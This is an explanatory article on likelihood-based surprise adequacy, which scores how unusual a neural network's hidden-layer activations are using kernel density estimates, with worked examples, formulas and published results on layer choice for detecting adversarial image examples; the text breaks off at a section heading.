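# Kernel density likelihood of hidden-layer activations as a novelty score for neural network test inputs

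## Why testers score how unusual a network's activations are

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare a neural network's internal response to a single input is, compared with its responses to the training data. Rarer responses get higher scores, and "surprise" here means only this rarity. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced LSA in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* to help testers decide which inputs to focus on.

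A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. For each input to the network, a neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, combines them, applies a simple function and passes on the result, which is called its activation for that input. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Its first hidden layers detect edges and colours, and its last ones combine these into noses, eyes, wheels and headlights. Programmers don't write these rules. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons until the outputs mostly match the labels, which are the correct answers people have attached to the training data.

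### Labels cost more than test inputs

To test a trained network, a tester runs it on inputs from outside the training data and checks its answers. Running the network takes little effort, but checking its answers requires a correct answer for every input. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, point out that people build such systems because they do not already have the answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In practice, somebody has to label each input by hand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, note that several annotators typically cross-check a label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis need annotators with specialist knowledge.

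In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of labelling images for a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface. Hyundai's own costs are confidential, so they used Google Cloud's public rate of $0.87 per segment per worker. A typical image has five to ten segments, and they assumed three workers would label each image for reliability. At 24 frames a second, one second of video costs roughly $300 to $600 to label. If the network handles unsurprising images correctly, the company can label those last or leave them unlabelled.

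How much a good ordering saves depends on how common errors are. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that each label costs c and may reveal a fault worth v. Another label is worth buying only while the chance of a fault exceeds c/v, which is 5% if a label costs 1 dollar and a fault is worth 20. In one test, an image classifier made 1,196 errors on a pool of 10,000 pictures, so random labelling would find about 12 errors per hundred labels. They labelled the pictures on which the classifier was least certain first, and stopped when the recent yield fell below 5%. By then they had labelled 23.5% of the pool and found 79% of the errors, or about 40 per hundred labels. This gives an idea of what a good ordering is worth, but it isn't evidence for LSA, because the ordering came from the classifier's output probabilities.

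### Why counting does not rank inputs

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. This is useful because an ordinary program's decisions are visible in its code. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* that a trained network's decisions lie in its numerical parameters. Every picture goes through much the same multiplications and additions. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

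Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. In their example, a face-or-car classifier goes wrong only when its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active. A picture of a clown would expose the error, but random test pictures almost never will, because red noses are rare.

It is doubtful that more neuron coverage makes for better tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported that higher coverage went together with fewer defects found and less natural inputs in most of their configurations. A more basic difficulty is that neuron coverage describes a set of inputs, which makes it hard to use for choosing between two pictures. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and two neurons respond to one picture with 0.6 and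 0.6, and to another with 0.6 and 60. Both pictures activate two neurons, so the count is the same, even if no training picture drove the second neuron above 1.

K-multisection neuron coverage is a finer count, but it also does little to distinguish individual inputs. It divides the range of each neuron's training activations into k buckets and measures the fraction of buckets that the tests fill. Kim and colleagues observed that a single input gives each neuron one value, so it fills at most one bucket per neuron. Any input whose activations all lie within the training ranges therefore scores 1/k, or 0.1% with the 1,000 buckets they used. An input that pushes some neurons outside their ranges scores less, but the score doesn't reflect how far outside they went.

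Their remedy was to keep the activation values themselves. They record the values for chosen neurons in a fixed order and call the resulting list the input's activation trace. Running the network on an input produces its trace, with no label needed. In their 2020 study, Kim and colleagues compare the trace to the state values of an ordinary function during execution. A tester can store the traces of all training inputs once and then check whether any new input's trace falls among them.

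Testers score how unusual a network's activations are because they assume that networks are more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs. An input unlike the training data is usually called out-of-distribution. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with five sources of such inputs: corruption, deliberate attack, the passage of time, natural changes, and a changed mix of classes. A network can be very accurate on data like its training set and still fail on any of these.

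### Density on a single neuron

LSA uses a density estimate to score whether an input's activations fall among the training activations or somewhere else. A histogram, the most familiar density estimate, divides the range of values into bins and counts the observations in each, so its shape depends on where the bins begin. A kernel density estimate (KDE) avoids bins by placing a small smooth bump, the kernel, on every observation and averaging the bumps. The average is high where many observations are close together and low where there are none.

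Suppose the layer of interest has one neuron and the training set has three inputs, with activations 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The kernel is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a width (standard deviation) of 0.2. Its height at a distance u from its centre is exp(−u²/(2 × 0.2²)) / (0.2 × √(2π)), which is about 1.99 at the centre. Two new inputs produce activations of 1.2 and 2.0.

| | New activation 1.2 | New activation 2.0 |
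|---|---|---|
| Height of the bump on 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.000007 |
| Height of the bump on 1.2 | 1.99 | 0.00067 |
| Height of the bump on 1.4 | 1.21 | 0.0222 |
| Density (average of the three) | 1.47 | 0.0076 |
| LSA (minus the natural logarithm of the density) | −0.39 | 4.9 |

The minus sign gives rare traces high scores, and the logarithm puts very small densities on a manageable scale. The two scores differ by about 5.3 nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Each nat is a factor of about 2.72 in density, so the estimated density at 2.0 is about 190 times lower than at 1.2. Nearly all of the density at 2.0 comes from the closest training value, 1.4, which is three kernel widths away, and the other two training values together contribute about 3%.

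The score of −0.39 is negative because the density there is above one, which makes its logarithm positive. A density is probability per unit of activation, and only the area under the whole curve has to equal one. Most of that area here lies between 0.8 and 1.6, a range less than one unit wide, so the curve must rise above one somewhere within it. If all activations were ten times as large, and the kernel ten times as wide, the densities would be ten times smaller and the two scores would become 1.9 and 7.2, but the gap between them would stay at 5.3. Zero therefore doesn't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same estimate.

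Negative scores are common in practice. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set a range of LSA values to consider for each network in the journal version of their work, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023). The range began at −180 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and at −200 for a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For one network that predicts steering angles, it ran from −70 to 0.

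The scores depend on the kernel width, which was chosen to be 0.2. A kernel that is too narrow gives a spiky curve with gaps between the training points, while one that is too wide merges them into a single hump.

### From attack detector to test score

The method began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer while a person still sees the right one. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that an attack must push an image off that region because it changes nothing meaningful. Distances between raw pixels don't reliably show whether this has happened, but they expected the regions of the different classes to have simpler shapes in the network's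 deeper layers. So they fitted a KDE to the activations of the last hidden layer, using only training inputs of the class that the network predicted, and flagged an input when the negative logarithm of its density was too high. LSA is the same method apart from its name and some details of the kernel.

They also tracked individual images of digits through an attack that works in many small steps. As the attack went on, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the network changed its answer. In a larger comparison, they used a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacked image had a lower density than its original in 95.6% of cases on MNIST and 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Because any change might lower the density, they also compared the attacked images with copies that had random noise of equal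 size added. The attacked images still had the lower density in 90.0% of cases on MNIST and 69.6% on CIFAR-10, so the deliberate direction of the change mattered, much more consistently for digits than for photographs.

Feinman and colleagues recognized early that a density estimate easily detects adversarial examples that land far from the training data of the wrong class, but can miss those that land right beside it. For such cases they added a measure of uncertainty, obtained by running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Li and colleagues similarly note that, among ordinary errors, a score for atypical inputs tends to miss mistakes near the border between two classes, where an input can be quite typical and still ambiguous.

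Feinman and colleagues graded their detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here an adversarial example) above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two adversarial examples score 4.9 and 0.1, and two normal images score −0.4 and 1.0. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Density and uncertainty together did better than either measure alone, reaching 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

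Kim and colleagues, who presented LSA at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2019, call it an extension of this detector. They mainly changed its use. They wanted to select useful inputs from any source, whereas Feinman's group wanted to reject suspicious ones, and they applied the score to networks that steer cars as well as to classifiers. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) still includes LSA in a toolkit of test measures, and Zhang and colleagues include it among the 15 selection metrics they compare. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which surprise scores did not correlate with finding faults. Their own method still estimates the density of each class in a late layer, but from nearest neighbours instead of kernels.

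A detector treats an input as more suspicious the higher its score. When Kim and colleagues used the score for testing, they hypothesized that a good input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Their 2023 article explains that an input with too little surprise resembles the training data, so the network will probably get it right and the test will find nothing. An input with too much surprise is unlikely to turn up in real use. For example, a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs may score very high, but people who use the classifier for animals don't care if it gets the sign wrong.

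Kim and colleagues tested the lower half of this hypothesis by checking whether inputs with higher scores are harder to classify, and they reported that they are. They had no comparable test of the upper half. The score doesn't show where inputs stop being relevant, so in 2018 they set ceilings by hand of 2,000 for a layer of the MNIST network, 100 for one of the CIFAR-10 network, and 5 for one of the steering networks. They also retrained networks on samples of 100 images from narrower or wider ranges of surprise below such ceilings. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations, counting both LSA and a second, distance-based score. But every image was an altered version of a valid one, and none was as irrelevant as a traffic sign among animals. A tester who simply labels the highest-scoring inputs first is relying on the lower half alone, and will label irrelevant inputs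 like that before any others.

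## How the score is computed, step by step

The example with one neuron and three training inputs omits most of the computation. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of neurons whose activations tend to rise and fall together, and a classifier has several classes. Kim and colleagues handle this in two stages. In the first, which is done once and uses only the training data, a tester records the traces, drops the neurons that hardly vary, groups the traces by class and fits a KDE to each group. In the second, the tester runs each new input through the network and scores it with one of these KDEs.

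Kim and colleagues released code with the paper. Its example script uses the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier to score the test images and an attacked version of them. They later linked to a faster version by Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, described in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021). The old code ran the network twice on every input, once for the predicted class and once for the hidden activations. Weiss and colleagues get both from a single run, and checked that their version is functionally equivalent to the original.

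### From network to activation trace

In the MNIST example, the classifier has 50,000 training images, about 5,000 for each of the ten digits. If the chosen layer has 128 neurons and each outputs one value per image, the tester runs all the images through the network and saves 6.4 million values, which take up about 26 megabytes at four bytes each. The steps are the same for any layer, but the choice of layer can change the results a great deal.

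Convolutional layers need an extra step. Each channel in such a layer checks every position in the image for one small pattern and produces a grid of values called a feature map. A layer with 64 channels of 24 × 24 positions produces 36,864 values per image, far more than the 5,000 traces available for one digit. SciPy's *gaussian_kde*, a Python function for kernel density estimates, stops with an error when there are more values per image than traces.

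If each feature map becomes a single number, the trace has only 64 values. Kim and colleagues evidently did this, because they count only 320 neurons in their MNIST network, and a single full-sized feature map for a 28-by-28-pixel image would hold several hundred values.

Their definition of a trace doesn't specify how to turn a map into one number. The mean over all positions is the simplest choice, but *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which looks for groups of inputs that produce similar activations in a layer, compares several. The maximum reflects a pattern's peak strength, while the mean reflects how much of it there is overall. Suppose one map has the values 0, 0, 0 and 8, and another has 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both have a mean of 2, but their maxima are 8 and 2. Recording the standard deviation alongside the mean would also separate them, but it requires two numbers per channel.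 With means alone, LSA can't distinguish one intense spot from a faint pattern spread across the picture, and none of these summaries records where the pattern was.

### Dropping neurons that hardly vary

Kim and colleagues next drop every neuron whose activations have a variance below 10⁻⁵, which is a standard deviation of about 0.003. They reason that such neurons add little information and slow the computation. For two deep layers of their CIFAR-10 network, they raised the threshold to 10⁻⁴. Another implementation, which Weiss and Tonella wrote for *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), also lets the tester keep a fixed number of the neurons with the highest variance.

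Which neurons are dropped depends on whether variance is measured over the whole training set or within each class. For example, a neuron that responds only to sevens varies a lot over the whole set but is zero for every image of a one. A tester who measures variance over the whole set will keep this neuron, and the density estimate for the ones will fail because its covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping the neuron for the ones alone would leave them with 127 neurons and the sevens with 128, so their densities would be in different units. The tester could instead drop every neuron that is constant within any class. All traces would then have the same length, but the sevens would lose a neuron that carries information about them.

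Kim and colleagues' published formula uses one set of neurons for the whole layer, which suggests that all classes share it. Weiss and Tonella build a separate scorer for each class, and each selects its own neurons, so two classes can end up with different sets.

### One estimate per predicted class

For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compute per-class LSA, which compares a new input only with the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. If the network classifies a training image of a four as a nine, that image's trace goes with the nines. Kim and colleagues group traces by predicted class, even though the training images have correct labels, because a new input has no label and can be matched to a group only by its predicted class. The score for an input classified as a seven therefore measures how unusual it is among the training images that the network classifies as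 sevens.

Kim and colleagues argue that an input can be surprising for its class without being surprising relative to the whole training set. For example, an image that the network classifies as a seven might have a trace that is rare among sevens but close to the traces of many ones, so it would look ordinary among all 50,000 training traces.

Fitting the classes separately also avoids too wide a kernel. The default kernel's width is proportional to the spread of the data, and pooling several classes makes that spread much larger. Suppose that, in some direction, two classes of 5,000 traces centre on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Pooled, they have a standard deviation of about 5.1, and in a 128-neuron layer the default rule gives a kernel 0.93 times as wide, or about 4.8. An activation of 5, which neither class produces, is then only about one kernel width from both centres.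 If the tester fits the classes separately, each kernel is about 0.94 wide, and 5 is more than five kernel widths from either centre. According to SciPy's documentation, estimates for data with several peaks tend to be too smooth.

Implementations differ in whether they separate the classes by default. The code from Kim and colleagues does, because it treats a task as classification unless told otherwise. In Weiss and Tonella's toolkit, dnn-tip, the basic call for LSA takes only the training activations and fits a single estimate to all of them. The toolkit's documentation page, *Surprise Adequacy*, recommends fitting by class for classifiers, which requires a different function.

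### A kernel shaped like the data

The kernel needed only a width for one neuron, but for 128 it also needs a shape, which comes from the covariance matrix S of the group's traces. S has 128 rows and 128 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron. Every other entry is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their means, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. S is symmetric, so 8,256 of its 16,384 entries are distinct.

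An example with two neurons shows why the kernel's shape matters. Suppose each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One training trace differs from a new trace by (1, 1), and another differs from it by (1, −1). The first difference follows the trend in the data, while the second goes against it because one neuron is higher and the other lower. A round kernel would treat the two training traces as equally close, since both are at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the new trace.

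Whitening corrects for this. It first rotates the axes so that one runs along the trend and the other across it. The variances in these directions are 1.8 and 0.2. It then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 1.34 along the trend and 0.45 across it. The first difference shrinks from 1.41 to 1.05, and the second grows to 3.16. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of one in every direction, so a round kernel makes sense.

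A Gaussian kernel with the covariance matrix S has the same effect without a change of coordinates. If u is the difference between two traces, the kernel's height depends on uᵀS⁻¹u, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. This value is 1.11 (1.05 squared) for the difference (1, 1) and 10 (3.16 squared) for (1, −1).

The general proof is short. For any invertible covariance matrix one can find a matrix L with S = LLᵀ. Multiplying every trace by L⁻¹ gives new coordinates whose covariance matrix is L⁻¹S(L⁻¹)ᵀ, and this is the identity matrix, so they are whitened. Then:

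uᵀS⁻¹u = (L⁻¹u)ᵀ(L⁻¹u) = the squared length of L⁻¹u

The right-hand side is the ordinary squared distance in whitened coordinates. A kernel shaped by the data's covariance is therefore a round kernel in those coordinates. Measuring the distance from the data's mean instead of from a training trace gives the Mahalanobis distance.

SciPy's function, originally written by Kern (2004), uses a triangular matrix L, the Cholesky factor, instead of rotating and dividing. The two methods give coordinates that differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change any distances.

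### The full formula

The bandwidth matrix H sets the size and shape of the kernel. In SciPy it is the covariance matrix multiplied by the square of a single number, the bandwidth factor h, so H = h²S. Kim and colleagues set h by Scott's rule, which makes it n^(−1/(d+4)) for n traces of d values each. The kernel for a difference u is:

K(u) = exp(−½ uᵀH⁻¹u) / ((2π)^(d/2) × √(det H))

The numerator falls from 1 towards 0 as the difference grows. The denominator normalises the kernel so that the total volume under it equals one. It contains the determinant of the covariance matrix H, written det H. The square root of det H is the product of the standard deviations along the kernel's principal axes, so it measures how much space the kernel occupies. Because the total volume is fixed, a kernel that occupies less space must be taller.

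If a(x) is the trace of the new input and a(xᵢ) is the trace of training input i in its group, the density and the score are:

f(x) = (1/n) × the sum over i of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

With one neuron and H = 0.2², the kernel is the bell curve from the earlier example. With more neurons, f is the joint density of their activations, so a trace can score high even if each neuron's value is ordinary, as long as the values rarely occur together.

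Published versions of the formula differ. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), which compares LSA with other ways of choosing test inputs, gives LSA as the density itself, without the minus sign or the logarithm. A score computed that way ranks inputs in the opposite order, with the most familiar first.

### Scoring a handwritten seven

Writing the logarithm out splits the score into parts that are easier to follow:

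LSA(x) = log n + (d/2) log 2π + d log h + ½ log(det S) − log(the sum over i of exp(−rᵢ²/(2h²)))

Here rᵢ is the distance in whitened coordinates from the new trace to training trace i. Only the last term varies between inputs that the network puts in this class.

Suppose the network calls a new image a seven, and all 128 neurons pass the variance threshold. The group has 5,000 traces, so h is 5,000^(−1/132), or about 0.94. Suppose also that the group's standard deviations along the rotated axes, before whitening, have a geometric mean of 0.1. The image's nearest training trace is at a whitened distance of 12, and all the others are at 13 or more. The network also calls a second image a seven, but its nearest training trace is at a whitened distance of 40, and all the others are at 41 or more.

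| Part of the score | Ordinary seven | Strange seven |
|---|---|---|
| log n | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| (d/2) log 2π | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| d log h | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| ½ log(det S) | −294.7 | −294.7 |
| Minus the log of the sum | 81.9 | 910.2 |
| LSA | about −95 | about 733 |

Both scores lie in the range from −180 to 2,000 that Kim and colleagues set for their MNIST network in 2023. The ordinary seven has a negative score mainly because the group occupies so little space. As in the one-neuron example, rescaling all activations by the same factor would shift both scores equally, so the gap would remain 828 nats. Each class has its own covariance matrix and so its own value of ½ log(det S), which makes it harder to compare the scores of an apparent seven and an apparent one.

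In this example, the nearest trace almost entirely determines the result. For the ordinary seven, the other 4,999 traces together add at most 0.3% to the sum, even though a distance of 13 is not much greater than 12. This is because the exponential of a squared distance magnifies small differences, and in 128 dimensions even the nearest neighbour is many kernel widths away, although the default kernel is nearly as wide as the whole group.

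### Why software works with logarithms

A program that followed the published formula literally would compute the density first and then take its logarithm. The largest term in the strange seven's sum is exp(−910), or about 10⁻³⁹⁵, and the usual 64-bit number format can't represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Every term would therefore round to zero, making the density zero and the score infinite. The same would happen to any input whose nearest training trace was more than about 36 away in whitened coordinates. The most surprising inputs would all tie, so a tester couldn't rank them.

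The remedy is to factor out the largest term before adding. Suppose a sum has three terms with exponents −910, −912 and −915. Its logarithm is −910 + log(1 + exp(−2) + exp(−5)), or about −909.87. The remaining exponentials are of manageable size, and −910 is never exponentiated. SciPy's *gaussian_kde* has one method that returns the density and another, *logpdf*, that returns its logarithm through a separate routine. LSA is the negative of the value that *logpdf* returns.

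### Models without classes

Kim and colleagues also scored two networks that predict steering angles from camera images, Dave-2 and Chauffeur. These networks output a number, so there is no predicted class to determine which group to use. The tester instead fits one KDE to the traces of all 101,396 training images and scores every new image against it. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Kim and colleagues chose a convolutional layer for both networks. They didn't use their distance-based score here because it relies on boundaries between classes.

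A single density estimate can't show whether a trace fits the network's prediction. Suppose Dave-2 predicts a straight course for an image whose trace resembles those of sharp bends. If the training set has plenty of sharp bends, the image will get a low novelty score. In a classifier, per-class LSA could detect this kind of mismatch. For steering angles, a tester could do something similar by dividing the angles into ranges and treating each range as a class, provided each range had enough traces. Another option is Weiss and Tonella's toolkit, which can cluster similar traces and fit a separate scorer to each cluster, though it does this with the Mahalanobis distance instead of a KDE.

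Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so for the Hyundai road images, Kim and colleagues gave each pixel its own trace. They fitted a density estimate to the traces from each class and scored each new pixel against the estimate for its class. The formula is unchanged, but a single image contributes as many traces as it has pixels.

### SciPy and scikit-learn compute different scores

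Two well-known Python functions for kernel density estimation give different LSA values. SciPy's *gaussian_kde* uses the full covariance matrix, as described above. *KernelDensity* is in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In version 0.23.2, which Debian's *_kde.py* reproduces, its bandwidth is a single number, so the kernel is round in the original coordinates and has the same width for every neuron.

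Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 across the training data and another has 0.1, and a new trace differs from a training trace by 0.5 in both. *KernelDensity* counts the two differences equally. If the neurons are uncorrelated, *gaussian_kde* measures each difference in standard deviations, so the first is 0.05 and hardly matters, while the second is 5 and largely determines the score. On raw activations, *KernelDensity* therefore responds mostly to the neurons that vary most. This isn't necessarily worse, because some of the small variations that whitening magnifies may be noise. *KernelDensity* also doesn't invert a covariance matrix, so it can't fail at that step. But its scores differ from those Kim and colleagues defined using a bandwidth matrix and Scott's rule.

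SciPy's *gaussian_kde* and scikit-learn's *KernelDensity* are easy to confuse in the literature. Weiss and Tonella write that, as far as they know, all public code for papers on surprise adequacy relies on scikit-learn's density estimate, but their footnote links to *gaussian_kde*. They also describe crashes caused by an imprecise covariance matrix, and a fix that adds a small number to its diagonal. *KernelDensity* has no such matrix, so they must mean SciPy's function.

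*KernelDensity* gives the same score as SciPy if the tester whitens the traces first. The tester multiplies every trace by L⁻¹, sets the bandwidth to h, takes minus the log density and adds ½ log(det S). The added term corrects for the change of units, and leaving it out shifts all scores in a group by the same amount. Anomalib, a library for finding anomalies in images, uses a similar method in its density estimate. It multiplies the features by a bandwidth matrix and applies a spherical kernel to the squared Euclidean distances.

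## Which layer to measure

The handwritten seven in the last example had a trace of 128 values because the tester had chosen a layer with 128 neurons. Choosing another layer of the same network changes the density estimate and often the ranking of the test inputs. Many testers choose the last hidden layer, a practice that goes back to the attack detector LSA developed from.

### Reasons for and against the deepest layer

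Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because they expected the classes to have simpler shapes there and because it had a manageable number of neurons. They didn't compare it with any other layer. Weiss and Tonella give similar reasons for using only later layers, which process higher-level features and produce short traces that save time and memory. They also suspect that earlier LSA code avoided crashes partly by using a layer with few neurons.

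The main argument against measuring the last hidden layer is that training shapes it to tell the classes apart. A digit classifier doesn't need the background texture to recognize a digit, so a seven on a checked background may activate that layer in much the same way as any other seven. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) that features that separate the classes may be the wrong ones for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

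Many classifiers take this separation to an extreme called neural collapse, described in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Late in training, when the network makes almost no errors on its training data, the final traces of each class shrink towards their mean. This could help a density estimate, because even a small departure from a tight cluster stands out, but it could also hurt, because a strange input that the network maps into the cluster gets a low novelty score.

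Attacks are another reason to measure earlier layers. The network computes its output directly from the last hidden layer, so a successful attack has to move that layer's trace to the wrong class's side of the boundary, but it doesn't have to make the earlier traces resemble those of the wrong class.

### One detector per layer

Kim and colleagues tested the assumption in 2018 by building a separate attack detector for each layer. For each of five attacks, they made 10,000 adversarial examples from the 10,000 MNIST test images, and did the same for CIFAR-10. Each detector was a logistic regression that converts an image's LSA into a probability that the image is adversarial. They fitted it on 1,000 original and 1,000 attacked images and measured its ROC-AUC on the remaining 18,000. A logistic regression on one score either keeps or reverses the order of the images, so the ROC-AUC depends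 on how well LSA at that layer ranks them.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. BIM-A and BIM-B take many small steps, but BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input, while BIM-B continues well beyond that point. JSMA repeatedly picks a pair of pixels that can push the output toward a chosen wrong class and changes them by a fixed amount. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the input.

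The tables list the layers from shallowest to deepest. An "activation" layer applies the activation function, and a "pool" layer shrinks each feature map by keeping the largest value in every small patch. The last column is the unweighted average of the results for the five attacks.

| MNIST, LSA | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation_1 | 100.00% | 99.94% | 100.00% | 98.17% | 99.48% | 99.5% |
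| activation_2 | 100.00% | 99.46% | 100.00% | 94.42% | 99.23% | 98.6% |
| pool_1 | 100.00% | 99.73% | 100.00% | 99.08% | 99.61% | 99.7% |
| activation_3 (last hidden) | 93.29% | 81.70% | 86.73% | 94.45% | 37.96% | 78.8% |

On MNIST, each of the three earlier layers separates FGSM images from the originals perfectly, while the last hidden layer reaches 93.29%. The last hidden layer does worse than chance on C&W images, which tend to get lower novelty scores there than the originals.

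| CIFAR-10, LSA | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation_1 | 72.91% | 61.59% | 63.30% | 76.85% | 74.01% | 69.7% |
| activation_2 | 89.59% | 62.17% | 73.20% | 80.33% | 75.98% | 76.3% |
| pool_1 | 93.31% | 61.79% | 78.89% | 82.64% | 73.48% | 78.0% |
| activation_3 | 86.75% | 62.69% | 76.93% | 80.33% | 79.02% | 77.1% |
| activation_4 | 83.31% | 62.73% | 86.15% | 80.86% | 80.42% | 78.7% |
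| pool_2 | 82.82% | 61.16% | 89.69% | 80.61% | 73.85% | 77.6% |
| activation_5 | 83.80% | 60.64% | 96.31% | 79.56% | 64.60% | 77.0% |
| activation_6 | 63.85% | 51.90% | 99.74% | 66.99% | 60.40% | 68.6% |
| pool_3 | 63.46% | 51.86% | 99.77% | 67.62% | 56.21% | 67.8% |
| activation_7 | 67.96% | 61.09% | 92.18% | 83.02% | 76.85% | 76.2% |
| activation_8 (last hidden) | 59.28% | 52.66% | 99.60% | 73.26% | 62.15% | 69.4% |

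On CIFAR-10, the best layer depends on the attack. FGSM is easiest to detect at pool_1, the third of the 11 layers, and BIM-B at pool_3, the ninth. A tester who chose pool_3 for its near-perfect result on BIM-B would get 63.46% on FGSM and little better than guessing on BIM-A. The best single layer across attacks is activation_4, in the middle of the network, with an average of 78.7%. Knowing the best layer for each attack in advance would raise the average to 83.9%. The last hidden layer isn't the best choice for any attack on either dataset.

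Differences of one or two points between layers in these tables may be noise, since each table comes from one trained network. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture 100 times, the ROC-AUC of LSA against FGSM images ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%. That range is too narrow to explain the fall from 93% to 59% on FGSM.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a distance-based score alongside LSA. It divides the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. On CIFAR-10 it worked best at the last hidden layer for BIM-B, JSMA and C&W, reaching 94.53% on C&W, compared with 62.15% for LSA at the same layer. This makes sense if deep layers mainly separate classes, because the distance-based score compares classes directly, while per-class LSA uses only one.

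In their 2023 extension, Kim and colleagues added SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a third score, the Mahalanobis distance. They fitted each detector on only 1% of the images and tested all three scores with five attacks on each of three datasets and four attacks on CIFAR-100, for a total of 57 cases. The deepest layer was best in only 17 of them. Some of these 17 could be luck, since the MNIST network has just three activation layers to choose from. The count pools all three scores, so it doesn't show how often the deepest layer was best for LSA.

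Both studies measured only how well the scores detect attacks, so the best layer for finding ordinary misclassified images could be different. Kim and colleagues chose the layers for their other experiments by hand, and their 2023 default for CIFAR-10 was activation_6, which had the second-lowest average in the 2018 results.

### What changes with depth

Early layers are sensitive to pixel noise because their filters detect edges and fine texture. Suppose a filter outputs 0 on a blank background, and an attack adds noise that makes the output vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so the noise no longer cancels out and the average over the background rises to about 0.04. If that average normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 between images, the attacked image is four standard deviations from normal on this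 neuron alone. Handwritten digits have large blank backgrounds, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount up or down. This probably explains why the early MNIST layers have perfect scores.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, report results that fit this explanation. They measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a network for chest X-rays, averaging each feature map into one number. Detection was generally better just after a ReLU than at the steps before it, where positive and negative deviations can still cancel in the average. Abdelzad and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values.

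Deeper layers respond more to an attack's effect on the prediction. BIM-B keeps altering the image after the prediction has changed, and on CIFAR-10 its detection rises from 63% at the first layer to over 99% at activation_6. BIM-A stops at the decision boundary and is hard to detect at any depth. It also changes the image much less. In Feinman and colleagues' version of the attacks, the average change to a CIFAR-10 image had a Euclidean length of 0.48 for BIM-A, 2.14 for BIM-B and 2.74 for FGSM.

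Averaging over positions dilutes small anomalies. An object that covers 5% of a feature map and raises the activation there by 2 raises the map's mean by only 0.1. Later layers have coarser maps, and each position depends on a larger part of the image, so the same object can affect a larger share of the map. Later layers aren't always better, though. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image onto X-rays, larger squares were easier to detect, but detection still worked better with earlier layers than with later ones.

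Classes also move apart with depth. Abdelzad and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the last hidden layer, the ten classes formed ten small clusters, and unfamiliar images formed a large cluster that was hard to separate from them. In a well-chosen early layer, all the familiar images formed a single cluster, with the unfamiliar ones outside it. Fitting a separate KDE to each class should therefore matter less in early layers, where the classes overlap.

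Convolutional networks usually have more channels in their later layers, which gives the activation traces more dimensions and makes their density harder to estimate. This puts deep layers at a disadvantage for LSA in particular, and the effect is hard to separate from the other effects of depth.

### Why not use every neuron?

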